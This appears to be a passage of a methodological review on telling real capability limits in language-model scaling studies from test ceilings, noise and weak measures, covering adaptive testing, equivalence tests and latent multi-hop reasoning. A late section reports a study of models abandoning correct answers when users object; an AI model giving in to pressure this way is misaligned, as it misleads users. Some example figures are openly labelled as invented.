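| "A" before a consonant | 1 | no | −0.8 |
| "An" before a vowel | 1 | yes | 0.7 |
| Rhyme eight tokens ahead | 8 | yes | 2.1 |

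The numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted such a model to probes or patches, but they show how few parameters the method needs. Ten models and 200 stimuli give 2,000 responses, which are used to estimate three weights instead of 200 difficulties. The formula also predicts the difficulty of stimuli that nobody has written yet. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) names the small number of parameters as the great advantage, and notes that the method still assumes a single ability per test-taker.

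How well features predict difficulty depends on how similar the items are. Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018) generated number puzzles from five kinds of mental operation, and all five significantly predicted difficulty (*Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*). Paquin and Jain note that in educational tests with one kind of item, text features explain 10 to 30 per cent of the variance in difficulty.

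On MMLU, which mixes 57 subjects, Paquin and Jain's nine text features, including depth of reasoning and density of names, explained only 3.6 per cent. Even a neural encoding of each whole question and its options explained about 13 per cent.

Stimuli for probes and patches often come from templates, so they resemble the number puzzles more than MMLU, but the rules behind the puzzles were tested on people. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, distinguish radicals, the design features that set an item's difficulty, from incidentals, surface features that don't affect it. The choice of name in a puzzle is an incidental for a person but could be a radical for a language model if the tokenizer splits one name into four pieces and leaves another whole.

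Because features never predict difficulty perfectly, the formula needs an error term for each item. Without one, the fit treats all leftover differences between stimuli as chance and understates the uncertainty in the weights. Paquin and Jain included an error term by first estimating the difficulties from their 1,000 models and then regressing them on the features. With ten models, the first step is too noisy, so the features and responses have to be fitted together. McCarthy, Yancey and colleagues (2021), in *Jump-Starting Item Parameters for Adaptive Language Tests*, did this for a language test with about 4,000 items. Their estimates improved rapidly with about six responses per item, which is no more than a scaling study has. But those responses came from some 500 people, and six models would provide much less information about how difficulty varies across test-takers.

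A feature may also affect difficulty for only some models or items. In Paquin and Jain's data, a high density of names made science and mathematics questions harder but had no effect on the rest. In a scaling study, distance might hurt small models much more than large ones. A single set of weights would then misstate the difficulties at both ends of the size range and distort the ability curve. Researchers can check for this by fitting the weights separately to the smaller and larger models, if each group is big enough to give usable estimates.

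For a more demanding check, a researcher could estimate the weights from rhymes two, four and eight tokens ahead, record the difficulty they imply at sixteen tokens, and then run the sixteen-token stimuli on models not used in the fit. If the prediction failed, distance would not be a safe basis for building harder items.

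## Choosing and building harder items adaptively

Once researchers have estimated the difficulty of each item, they can give each model the items near its level. Adaptive testing automates that choice, but it is limited to existing items, and a scaling study is most likely to run short of hard items for its largest models. Researchers therefore also need ways to build harder ones.

### The adaptive loop

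An adaptive test needs a bank of items with known difficulties and a target for the standard error.

1. Start with a provisional ability, such as the average of the calibration models.
2. Compute the information of every unused item at the current estimate, and give the model the most informative one.
3. Record whether the response is right.
4. Re-estimate ability from all the responses so far.
5. Stop if the standard error has reached the target or the bank is empty. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

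After a single right answer, the maximum-likelihood estimate in step 4 is infinite. Researchers therefore usually add a prior, a bell curve that describes which abilities are plausible before any answers come in. With a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the estimate is the θ that maximizes

Σ[x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)] − θ²/8

and its standard error is about 1/√(ΣI + 1/4). Here is how the first four steps could go with a bank that has items at every half unit of difficulty, all with a = 1 and no guessing:

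| Step | Item difficulty | Response | New estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | right | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | right | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2 | right | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | wrong | 2.0 | 1.0 |

To bring the standard error down to 0.3, the test would need about 40 more items near θ = 2.

When items differ in discrimination, an item that is too easy can be more informative than one that matches the ability level exactly. An item with a = 2 that is one unit too easy provides information of 0.42, while a perfectly matched item with a = 1 provides 0.25. The loop therefore tends to select items with high estimated discrimination, including those whose estimates are high only because the calibration data were noisy.

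### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used this loop to follow language models through training. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models from a public leaderboard, fitting a separate two-parameter model to each. They then tested six other models, with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, at 61 to 94 checkpoints each.

Hofmann and colleagues compared adaptive selection with random selection and scored the random items both by accuracy and by estimated ability. To measure validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same ability, and checked how far off the prediction was. For variance, they measured how much the score jumped between checkpoints, relative to its total change. For saturation, they correlated the score with training progress, so a score that always rises gets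 1.

| Measure | Items | Random, accuracy | Random, ability | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Error in predicted rank | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Jumps between checkpoints | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Jumps between checkpoints | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Correlation with training progress | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Correlation with training progress | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

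With 500 items, nearly all the gain in validity comes from estimating ability instead of accuracy, and adaptive selection adds little. But selection more than halves the noise. It also avoids mislabelled questions, probably because a question with the wrong answer key discriminates poorly. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

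In one of their examples, adaptive testing removed a flat curve. Over the last 30 per cent of training, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model's accuracy fluctuated around one level on 500 random items from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, but its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. No outside measure confirms that the model was still improving at commonsense completion, but noise would be unlikely to produce such a steady rise.

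The loop can also stop when it reaches a target precision instead of after a fixed number of items. For an earlier OLMo model on HellaSwag, reaching that precision took about 20 items early in training and over 80 midway through.

### Six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same method to safety tests, counting a safe response as right. They repeatedly set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the others, and checked how closely a short test reproduced the ten models' ranking on the full benchmark. The last two columns give the rank correlations:

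| Benchmark | Models | All items | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | about 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

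Six adaptively chosen items were enough on AIR-Bench, but random selection did as well on HarmBench and clearly better on SafetyBench. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that adaptive selection helps most when items differ widely in discrimination. That fits AIR-Bench but not SimpleSafety, where discrimination varied least and adaptive selection still helped. Poor calibration may explain the SafetyBench result. With ten models set aside, only 19 remained to estimate the parameters of 11,435 items, so many items must have seemed highly discriminating by luck, and adaptive selection tends to pick such items.

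The study also reports that ability estimates separate models whose raw scores bunch at the top. On the Anthropic Red Team items, 67 of the 77 models scored above 0.95, and their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Part of that separation is real, because a score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe responses in 1,000 and a score of 0.999 means one. But the difference between 0.998 and 0.999 is a single response in 1,000, even if the ability scale places the two models far apart. The ranking test can't show whether the finer distinctions are real, because it compares rankings from short tests with the ranking by raw score.

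### When the bank has no harder items

Adaptive selection can't measure a model that is too strong for the item bank. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model quickly reaches these items, and the fitted parameters can't be used to rank them by difficulty.

The prior can then create a false plateau. Suppose a bank's fifty hardest items all have b = 2. A model with ability 8 gets all fifty right 88 per cent of the time, and one with ability 10 does so 98 per cent of the time. With the prior from the earlier example, any model that gets all fifty right receives an estimate of 5.6, so a plot of estimated ability against model size would flatten there. This is a task ceiling, but it is harder to spot than an accuracy of 1 because the ability scale has no visible top. Researchers should therefore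 plot the share of correct responses on the hardest items next to the ability curve.

### Staircases: counting until the count fails

Researchers need not run out of hard items if they can make a task steadily harder, for example by lengthening a list. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted the items in lists of up to 20. Accuracy rose from 78 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 96 at 4 billion and 100 at 9 billion, and larger models stayed at the ceiling. The obvious next step would be to test longer lists.

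A staircase, a method from experiments on human perception, raises the load after a success and lowers it after a failure. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, used one in May 2026 to measure how far 126 model variants could count a repeated symbol, such as a row of a's separated by commas. The staircase started at around 32 items. At each level L, the model counted 16 sequences with random lengths between 0.8L and 1.2L, so it could not pass by giving the same number every time. If its average error was below 5 per cent of L, the sequences got longer. If not, the staircase searched between the longest level passed and the shortest failed, halving the gap each time.

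The 5 per cent tolerance still allowed small errors. The later version of the study, Dai and Fan (2026), *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, requires exact counts, and it replaces the staircase with a test of every length in ascending order. Dai and Fan define counting capacity as the length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. They estimate it by fitting a cut-off length, with one success rate above 0.5 before it and another below 0.5 after it. In 284 of 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated slip, so a test that stopped at the first error would nearly always have stopped too early.

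Counting capacity is the number of items at which a model is about equally likely to succeed or fail, which makes it an ability estimate in the sense of item response theory. Among 205 models, the median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627, on a test that allowed for 3,000 items. Across the 103 models with a published size, capacity correlated at 0.69 with parameter count. *The Position Curse* used 20-item lists in a different format, but the contrast suggests that the flat stretch in its results was due to the limit on list length.

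Slow growth on this open-ended scale is also informative, because nothing in the task stopped newer models from scoring higher. Across release years, the median capacity grew by a factor of only 1.6 in total, while the typical context window (the amount of text a model can take in) grew about 80-fold. The mix of large and small models may differ between years, however, so the yearly medians aren't a clean scaling curve. Letting models reason before answering didn't help the typical model. In 77 comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many output tokens.

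A staircase that raises the load after every right answer and lowers it after every wrong one settles where the probe is right 50% of the time. A probe with only two labels can reach that rate by guessing, so it needs a different rule. If the load rises only after two right answers in a row and still falls after every wrong one, the staircase settles where the chance of two right answers in a row is 50%, which means the probe is right about 71% of the time.

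### Stimuli on which models disagree

Some stimuli have no load to turn up. Researchers can then look for stimuli that separate particular models, which vision scientists call controversial stimuli. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, built images that one network recognizes as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. For networks A and B, they scored an image by

controversy = min{pA(7), 1 − pA(3), pB(3), 1 − pB(7)}

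where pA(7) is the probability that network A gives to a 7 being in the image. The score is high only if each network sees its own digit and rejects the other one. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels to raise the score and kept images that reached 0.75. Thirty people then judged 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. At least one network had to be wrong about each controversial image, so every human judgement counted against one of them.

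The same method separates language models that otherwise seem equal. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. On random pairs from Reddit, nine models nearly always preferred the same sentence and predicted people's answers about equally well. There was no significant difference between GPT-2 and a model that only counts two-word sequences, so a plot of accuracy from the two-word model to the transformers would have looked flat. On pairs chosen because two models disagreed, GPT-2 and RoBERTa did best and the two-word model did worst.

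Ties in brain-similarity scores can arise in the same way. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025) compared two versions of a speech-recognition network, one of which had extra training to resist small misleading changes to its input. The two versions made nearly identical predictions of fMRI responses to natural sounds, so their accuracy was almost equal. The researchers then synthesized sounds for which the predictions were uncorrelated and played them to six new people. The version with extra training predicted these responses slightly better than it had predicted responses to natural sounds, while the standard version's accuracy dropped to near zero. The same method could test whether a plateau in brain similarity across language models of different sizes comes from stimuli for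 which all the models make similar predictions.

*DISCO* (2025) shortens benchmarks by keeping the items on which models disagree most. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review that connects controversial stimuli to Bayesian optimal experimental design, which picks the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Adaptive testing applies the same idea to a single unknown, the ability θ.

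Selecting the stimuli on which models disagree exaggerates the difference between them, though. Suppose a small model gets 950 of 1,000 stimuli right, a large one gets 970, and they have ten errors in common. They disagree on 60 stimuli, of which the small model gets 20 right and the large one 40. The gap has grown from 2 percentage points to 33 without any new evidence. To add evidence, the researcher would have to write new stimuli like those 60 and test both models again, preferably along with models that weren't used to select the stimuli.

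Controversial stimuli can also change which model performs best. Across all the images in the digit experiment, a generative model, which learns what each digit looks like, best predicted human judgements. On the ordinary digits, networks trained only to tell digits apart did better. Similarly, a large model's advantage on controversial stimuli might not carry over to the stimuli a forecast covers.

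### What changes for internal measures

If a probe's training examples adapt to the model, each model gets a different probe, so the training set should be the same for every model and only the test items should adapt. Dai and Fan, for example, trained linear readouts of the count in six open models, using sequences within each model's capacity, and then applied them to longer ones. In the earliest layer they probed, the readout kept rising with the true count, at 0.3 to 0.5 times its earlier slope in five of the six models. In the last layer, it fell as the count rose. Some of this weakening may come from using the readouts outside their training range, which differed between models. Training every readout on the same full range of lengths would remove that difference.

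Once a researcher has run a bank of stimuli through a model and saved the hidden states, scoring each stimulus takes almost no further computation. Because information adds up across stimuli, scoring the whole bank gives at least as much information as scoring any selection from it, so choosing items one at a time brings little benefit. It makes more sense to work in rounds, by scoring everything, finding the ability levels at which the bank gives little information, and writing new stimuli for them. This mainly makes measurements of the largest models more precise, rather than saving computation. Activation patching is an exception, because every pair of prompts needs new runs at each layer and position, so selecting pairs can save a lot of computation.

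Giving every model the same items also makes calibration errors affect the models more evenly. In a fully adaptive test, large models get the hard items and small models the easy ones. If calibration overestimates the difficulty of all the hard items by half a unit, it raises the large models' estimated abilities by about half a unit and leaves the small models' unchanged, which tilts the whole curve. With only ten calibration models, errors of that size are likely for single items, and they can go in the same direction if the hard items share a feature that the calibration models handle badly. Spagliardi and colleagues also recommend fixed subsets when comparability matters most.

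Harder items may also measure a different ability. A researcher could make a counting test harder by adding more things to count, changing the symbols or giving the model a second task. One frontier model counted a's up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs did. Across 16 models and 11 such formats, differences between models explained 77 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of counting capacity, and the format explained 6 per cent. Among the six open models, whose capacities were much closer together, differences between models explained 39 per cent and the format explained 30 per cent. A scaling study that compares similar models is therefore more vulnerable to a change of format than a broad survey.

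Adding a second task is an even less certain way to raise difficulty. Dai and Fan had two models count while applying a rule to a row of digits, and in single scans this appeared to lower capacity by 36 and 28 per cent. When they scanned each model five times and compared the results with other material of the same length, the effect disappeared. In Claude Sonnet 5, following a chain of pointers did lower capacity in all five scans, to 67 per cent of its usual value. Studies that add a second task therefore need repeated measurements and controls of the same length.

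### A proposed redesign of the copying experiment

The copying experiment may have shown no clear trend with size because the task was too easy. The proposed design below would test that. Nobody has carried it out, and the item difficulties in it are invented.

The prompt lists 24 words, stars some of them, and tells the model to think about the starred words while it copies a sentence. Stars are safer than identifying words by position, such as the third and ninth, because *The Position Curse* reports that models have trouble finding list items that way. All 24 words appear in every prompt, so detecting that the model has read a word doesn't reveal whether the word was starred.

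Three features set the difficulty:

- the number of starred words (1, 2, 4 or 8)
- the length of the sentence (10, 40 or 160 tokens)
- interference: the sentence either has nothing to do with the list or contains words close in meaning to the unstarred ones

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) shows a good way to combine such features. It crosses 13 list lengths with five kinds of list, uses 20 lists for each combination, and gives every model the same 1,300 prompts. Here, 24 combinations with 40 prompts each make 960 prompts.

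For each prompt, the researcher picks one starred word and five unstarred words at random. The researcher then averages the cosine between the hidden state and each word's concept vector over the last five tokens of the sentence, and subtracts that word's usual value in prompts where it has no star. The response is correct if the starred word scores highest, which happens one time in six by chance. The researcher uses separate prompts with one starred word to build the concept vectors and choose the layer, then keeps both fixed.

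The design needs two controls. In the first, the researcher keeps the prompts the same but tells the model to ignore the stars. If the starred words still score highest, attention to marked tokens may explain the result, and a trend in the score would be weak evidence about the model's control. In the second, the researcher adds the concept vectors of one to eight words to the hidden states of an ordinary copying run, each at the strength typical of a single starred word. The scores on these runs estimate the highest attainable score. If the method identifies only 70 per cent of words when eight are present, a plateau at 70 per cent is a limit of the readout.

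A pilot on about ten models that are not in the main study supplies the difficulties. The researcher fits

b = w₀ + w₁ · log₂(starred words) + w₂ · log₂(length / 10) + w₃ · interference

with an error term for each prompt and a guessing rate of one in six. The fit leaves out the prompts with eight words and 160 tokens, so that the researcher can check whether the formula predicts their difficulty. Suppose the weights come out as −3, 1, 0.5 and 1. The expected scores are then:

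| Stimulus | Difficulty | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word, 10 tokens, no interference | −3 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| 4 words, 40 tokens, no interference | 0 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 8 words, 160 tokens, interference | 3 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

If these difficulties are right, the 960 prompts measure an ability of 3 with a standard error of 0.13, compared with 0.71 for 960 prompts of the easiest kind. Repeating the analysis with new concept vectors would show how much uncertainty the vectors add. If the largest models get more than 90 per cent of even the hardest prompts right, the researcher adds prompts with 16 starred words and runs every model on them.

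Before the main run, the researcher writes down the smallest growth that would matter, for example 0.5 units of ability for each tenfold increase in parameters, and what each result would mean:

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Easiest prompts flat near 1, harder ones rising with size | task ceiling in the easy version |
| Ability grows by less than the set margin in at least two model families, with scores on the harder prompts well above chance and well below the attainable maximum | capability limit over these sizes |
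| Harder prompts flat near one in six | task floor on those prompts |
| Scores flat at the level of the added concept vectors | limit of the readout |
| Starred words score as high when the model should ignore them | marking of tokens, not evidence of control |

Interpreting a flat curve as a capability limit also requires a growth estimate precise enough to rule out growth as large as the margin. If prompts with and without interference give curves of different shapes, the researcher reports the curves separately.

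## Telling "no growth found" from "growth ruled out"

Suppose a study estimates the ability of five models and finds growth of 0.1 units for every tenfold increase in size, with a p-value well above 0.05. This result doesn't show that ability has stopped growing, because the p-value would also be high if ability were growing and the study was too imprecise to detect it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often conclude from a non-significant result that an effect is absent, and recommends a different test for that purpose.

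### Power and the smallest growth that matters

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant trend if ability grows at a given rate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the common rule that a study has 80 per cent power to detect an effect 2.8 times its standard error. The rule assumes a large sample. With five models, the effect must be a little over 4 times its standard error for the same power, because the study estimates the scatter around the trend line from only five points.

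*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that growth is exactly zero. A researcher can show only that growth is smaller than some amount worth caring about. In trials of back pain treatments, for example, that amount is 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, the improvement at which patients start to feel slightly better. For a scaling curve, a reasonable threshold might be 0.5 units per tenfold increase in size, which would raise a model's success on items matched to its ability from 50 to 62 per cent.

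An equivalence test uses this amount as a margin. The researcher tries to reject two hypotheses, each at the 5 per cent level: that ability grows by 0.5 or more, and that it falls by 0.5 or more. Rejecting both is the same as finding that the whole 90 per cent interval for the slope lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The interval is

slope ± t × standard error

where t is 2.35 for five models. The table shows what three levels of precision would mean for the example.

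| Standard error | 90 per cent interval | Growth detectable with 80 per cent power | Chance of passing the equivalence test if true growth is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.84 to 1.04 | 1.7 | 4 per cent |
| 0.2 | −0.37 to 0.57 | 0.9 | 36 per cent |
| 0.1 | −0.14 to 0.34 | 0.4 | 96 per cent |

Two studies estimate the same slope, and neither finds a significant trend. If the standard error is 0.4, the data are compatible with both a steep decline and growth of twice the margin, so the result is inconclusive. With a standard error of 0.1, the researcher can report that ability grows by less than 0.5 units.

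The standard error depends on how far the models scatter around the line, σ, and on how widely their sizes are spread:

standard error = σ / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the logarithm (base 10) of the parameter count and x̄ is its average. For five models spaced evenly on this scale from 1 to 100 billion parameters, a standard error of 0.1 requires a scatter of 0.16 units. About 160 well-matched items per model would bring measurement error down to that level. But models also differ in their training data and methods, and no number of items removes that scatter. Doubling the number of models over the same range narrows the interval by 38 per cent. Spreading five models over a 10,000-fold range instead of a 100-fold one halves it, though a line fitted over so wide a range could average early growth with a late plateau.

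Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of model variants and found five equivalent with a margof 0.02 in loss, but all ten with a margin of 0.03. Alternatively, researchers can report the smallest margin that the data support, which would be 0.34 in the example. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for an AUROC based on more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for even an effect far too small to matter to differ significantly from chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also reports such margins, but calls them exclusion bounds and not evidence of equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand what size of effect would be negligible.

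An interval can also look misleadingly precise if the study counts repeated runs as independent samples. One equivalence test in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) rests on three runs per condition that differed only through randomness on the server, and the paper treats the result as only suggestive. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe more carefully, averaging repeated runs within each of ten models and calculating the standard error from the ten averages. A scaling study needs to treat models as its sample in the same way. It also needs an actual equivalence test. Oota and colleagues call their larger models "statistically equivalent" in brain similarity based on paired t-tests, which test for a difference.

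### Recalling two facts in a row

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete the sentence by reasoning, a model has to recall that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then who his mother is. The dataset contains 45,595 such prompts of 52 types.

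For the first step, the researchers converted the hidden state at the end of the description into a probability for the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They checked whether this probability was higher than in a prompt about the singer of "Thriller", or in one that changed the relation, such as "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". For the second step, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increases the probability of "Stevie Wonder" and checked whether this moved the model's prediction closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the share of prompts with the expected change, at the layer where that share was highest. Chance is 0.5 throughout.

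| Measure | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, other song | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First step, other relation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second step | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Yang and colleagues wrote that the flat second step might reflect a fundamental limitation of current architectures or pretraining. They also said their method might underestimate the ability, because it checks only one of the ways a model could combine the facts.

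The trend rests on only three models, and the large number of prompts can't make up for that. A straight line through the second-step scores has a slope of −0.04 per tenfold increase in size, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.09. For the first step with another song, the slope is 0.07, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The data therefore give evidence that the first step improves with size, but don't rule out that the second improves just as fast.

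The second-step measure may also miss growth. It records whether the prediction moves in the right direction but not how far, so a larger model could make much more use of "Stevie Wonder" on the same share of prompts and get the same score. If the model already recalls him strongly, strengthening that recall may also have little effect. But the number of prompt types with a second-step score above 0.8 fell from 10 to 7 to 5 as the models grew, which is some evidence against hidden growth.

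### Latent reasoning after 2024

Later studies show that latent reasoning, in which a model combines facts without writing out the steps, has improved a good deal but can appear late. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In one test, a model receives the birth years of three people and, for three more people, only whose birth year each one shares. It must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3 per cent.

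All the models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters stayed within 5 points of guessing, as did the 8-billion-parameter models that use linear layers instead of ordinary attention. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 per cent, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came between the statements. On a simpler test that asks for a directly stated birth year, every model scored at least 99.1 per cent. A study of only the two smaller sizes would have found a flat line only because the task was too hard for those models.

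An ability can also stay at chance for a long time during training. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on synthetic two-step problems with distracting statements. The model guessed at random for a long time, then suddenly reached 100 per cent accuracy.

Both of these studies put the facts in the prompt, whereas the Llama-2 models had to recall them from training. Ward, Gould and Woodruff covered a wider range of tasks in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting the models write out any reasoning, and rated each task by how long it takes a person. The task length at which models succeed half the time has doubled about every 373 days (95 per cent interval 167 to 691) and is about three minutes for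 GPT-5.5. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra can answer some four- or five-step questions without writing out any reasoning.

None of these studies repeats the second-step measure from 2024, and newer models differ from Llama-2 in training as well as size. But the results make it very unlikely that the flat scaling on that measure reflected a lasting limit on language models' ability to combine facts.

### Giving in when a user objects

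*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, November 2026) studies what happens inside a model when it abandons a correct answer because the user objects. Eight models answered trivia questions from a pool of 568. The user then objected in one of four ways, for example by saying that an expert disagreed, and the model answered again.

On some questions, the model gave in to one objection and held firm against another. For each of these matched questions, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state before holding firm from the average before giving in. They averaged these differences over questions to get a direction, then tested it on a question left out of the calculation. They had decided in advance that a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 to be usable.

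| Model | Matched questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 17 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 61 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 66 | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75 | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 61 | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 84 | 0.569 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 84 | 0.655 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84 | 0.710 |

In Qwen, the score jumps between 3 and 7 billion parameters and then stops rising. Aamir and Bin Adil doubt that this is saturation. The largest model gave in least often, 15.1 per cent of the time, which left only 61 matched questions. A direction estimated from fewer examples is less precise and separates new cases less well.

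The paper gives no intervals for these scores. If each matched question counts as one independent pair, the standard error is about 0.04 at 7 billion parameters and 0.05 at 14 billion, which gives a rough 90 per cent interval of −0.16 to 0.04 for the change between them. That rules out another increase of 0.16, the size of the jump from 3 to 7 billion, but not modest growth or a real decline. The score at 7 billion is also the highest of the eight, so it is probably a little too high by chance.

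The shortage of examples probably explains less than half of the fall. Even if noise dominated the estimated direction, going from 75 to 61 questions would lower a score of 0.778 only to about 0.755, assuming the noise spreads evenly over all directions. Chance could easily account for the rest. Recalculating the smaller model's score many times, each time with a random 61 of its 75 questions, would directly test the effect of having fewer questions.

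Aamir and Bin Adil propose using more questions, or a task on which large models give in more often. Otherwise the problem will get worse, because a model that rarely gives in produces few examples of it.

The paper's intervention experiments include both kinds of null result. When the researchers removed the direction from the hidden states of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of correct answers that the model replaced with wrong ones fell by 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 8.3). In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share rose by 1.4 points, and the interval ran from a fall of 2.0 to a rise of 4.8. As the paper points out, this rules out an effect as large as the one in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share fell by 2.1 points, and the interval ran from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 2.1. Aamir and Bin Adil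 conclude that removing the direction does nothing in this model, but the interval includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the experiment did not rule out an effect as large as the one in the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Positive evidence for a capability limit

A narrow interval around a flat score doesn't establish a capability limit by itself. A convincing case would meet these conditions:

1. The scores level off well away from both chance and the attainable maximum.
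2. The items are informative at the level of ability where the plateau occurs.
3. Easier and harder items show the same plateau in ability.
4. A second method finds it too.
5. The interval rules out growth that would matter.
6. Ideally, a known mechanism explains why growth stops.

Each condition can hold when there is no limit, so the case depends on meeting them together.

**Scores should not be close to the minimum or maximum.** Most of the planning plateaus do not meet this condition, but a score in the middle of the range can also mislead. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested models on questions that require combining two facts, and removed those that models might answer because they had seen the facts together in training. The best models combined the facts in 80 per cent of cases when the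 intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5 per cent when it was a year. On a test with equal numbers of each, these models would score about 42 per cent, although most of the questions would be too easy or too hard to show much growth.

A control can be too easy to show that a method is sensitive. Aamir and Bin Adil tested their method by looking for a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one, and got a perfect AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models. This shows that the method can find an obvious direction, but it might still miss a faint one. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* has a better control. Using the same measure, it detected a loss difference of 0.033 (90 per cent interval 0.025 to 0.041) for a model of another design, which is only slightly more than its main margin of 0.03. The added concept vectors in the redesigned copying experiment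 could serve the same purpose. Researchers should run such a control at every model size, because sensitivity may fall as models grow.

In Allen-Zhu's experiment, scores on the easiest questions, about a directly stated year, were flat near 100 per cent. Scores on two-step questions improved at 8 billion parameters, but they stayed close to guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. Flat scores on both easier and harder items therefore help rule out growth only if both leave room for scores to move.

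Aamir and Bin Adil also searched for the best single attention head in each Qwen model. The best head's AUROC fell from 0.840 at 7 billion parameters to 0.800 at 14 billion, even though the larger model had 1,920 heads and the smaller one 784. This agrees with the first result, but both methods used the same matched questions, so a shortage of examples would affect both. A second method needs its own data and should also read the model in a different place, since *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* found that the best place to probe depends on the component within a layer as well as on the layer.

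A narrow interval doesn't rule out growth that the test can't detect. Models that score at the ceiling can pass an equivalence test even if their abilities differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes such a test, with a margin of 5 percentage points, for eight models that had all reached a ceiling. The test can reasonably check that the models score alike, but it can't show that they are equally able. Similarly, testing thirty models with the second-step measure from 2024 would give a narrow interval for the slope, but the measure still wouldn't register how far the predictions moved.

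The best-developed candidate mechanism for a limit on two-step recall is a shortage of layers. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that lower layers work out the intermediate answer and upper layers use it for the second step. If a model works out "Stevie Wonder" too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his mother. To test this, the researchers fed a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which often led the model to the right answer. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on chains of two, three and four steps. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of steps, and the training data needed grew exponentially.

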